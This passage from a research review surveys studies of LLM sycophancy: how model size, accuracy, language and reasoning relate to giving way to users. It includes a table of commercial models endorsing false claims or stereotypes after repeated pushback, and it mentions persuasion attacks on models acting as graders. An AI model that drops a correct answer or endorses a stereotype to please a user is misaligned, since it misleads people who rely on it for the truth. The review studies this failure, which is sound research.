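Manipulation can also come from the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early research in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Ren and colleagues likewise found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and resistance to sycophancy, so the more capable models of 2024 tended to be more sycophantic.

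On factual questions, however, newer results suggest that more accurate models are harder to manipulate. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 questions with a single correct answer, asking each with and without a user's opinion. Their sycophancy rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without an opinion but gets wrong when given a wrong one. Across the 14 models, this rate had a correlation of −0.73 with accuracy (confidence interval about −0.91 to −0.33), so the link is unlikely to be due to chance.

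The models in the sample ranged from 1 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, and most of the improvement came below 10 billion. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) also found a very strong link with size (−0.96) among small models that read images. Tiny models may give in to users largely because they have low confidence in their answers. Size was a much weaker guide among larger models, the ones most people would consider using. Seo and colleagues also found that larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when a user agreed with the wrong answer or suggested another wrong one.

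Other studies found no consistent benefit from size:

- In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had an average robustness to persuasion of 49.3%, compared with 32.5% for the version ten times as large.
- In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), which tested 14 models as judges of other models' answers, persuasion worked more often on GPT-4o than on the smaller GPT-4o mini.
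- In *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning models often did better than their non-reasoning relatives, however, including DeepSeek's R1 compared with its V3.

Most models are also more capable in some languages than in others, which allows the within-model comparison that the prompt-injection studies lacked. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared six languages and found that models were no less sycophantic in the languages where they were more accurate, and in several cases were more sycophantic. Since the same training produced the answers in every language, this suggests that more knowledge doesn't by itself make a model less sycophantic.

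### Current models under sustained pressure

Most of these studies used short exchanges. But in *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. They used 100 questions that contained a false assumption and 100 that contained a stereotype. The table shows how often, in per cent, the four commercial models in the study ended up endorsing the false assumption or the stereotype.

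| Model | False claim, 5 turns | False claim, 25 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 62 |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't initially give the correct answer. But DeepSeek and Gemini gave way on nearly every false claim, so ignorance can't be the main reason they did so. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have biased the results in its favour.

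Tang and colleagues examined the turns in which models with visible reasoning gave way. In 50% to 89% of those turns, the reasoning still contained the correct position. Reasoning can therefore help a model detect a conflict without determining which side it takes.

They also compared two versions of the small open model Olmo 3, one of which reasons at length before it replies. The two did about equally badly on false claims (88% with reasoning, 90% without). On stereotypes, the reasoning version gave way more often (62% compared with 44%). Developers trained the two versions differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause of this difference.

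More recent models have the same weakness. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and they failed on between 26.2% and 64.4% of its sycophancy conversations. Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced the rate for all eight, which again shows that behaviour can change a great deal while capability stays the same.

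A low sycophancy rate isn't always a good sign, because a model that never changes its answers can't be corrected when it is wrong. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that the small Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98.7% of valid corrections on a set of academic questions, while the more capable GPT-4o accepted 85.3%. Some of stronger models' resistance to manipulation may therefore be a general tendency to keep their answers, even when those answers are wrong.

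### From capability to abstraction

GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are exams, the 2024 capability score came mostly from knowledge and reasoning questions, and several studies measured capability only by the number of parameters. None of these measures is an abstraction test, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about ARC scores.

A rough calculation shows how weak an indirect link between abstraction and manipulation could be. ARC-AGI-2 scores had a correlation of 0.84 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and GPQA Diamond scores had a correlation of −0.31 with attack success. If the two exams are interchangeable, and abstraction is related to manipulation only through the capability such exams measure, the expected correlation between ARC-AGI-2 scores and attack success is 0.84 × −0.31, or −0.26. ARC-AGI-2 scores would then account for about 7% of the variation in attack success between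 models, and researchers would need nearly 60 independent models for a correlation of that size to reach statistical significance.

The real relationship could be stronger if abstraction helps a model recognise an instruction that doesn't belong, or weaker if training on grid puzzles has raised ARC scores without changing anything else. At least one model tested so far is a clear mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the ordinary ARC-AGI-1 tasks in *PotARCin* but gave in to nearly every false claim in Tang and colleagues' conversations.
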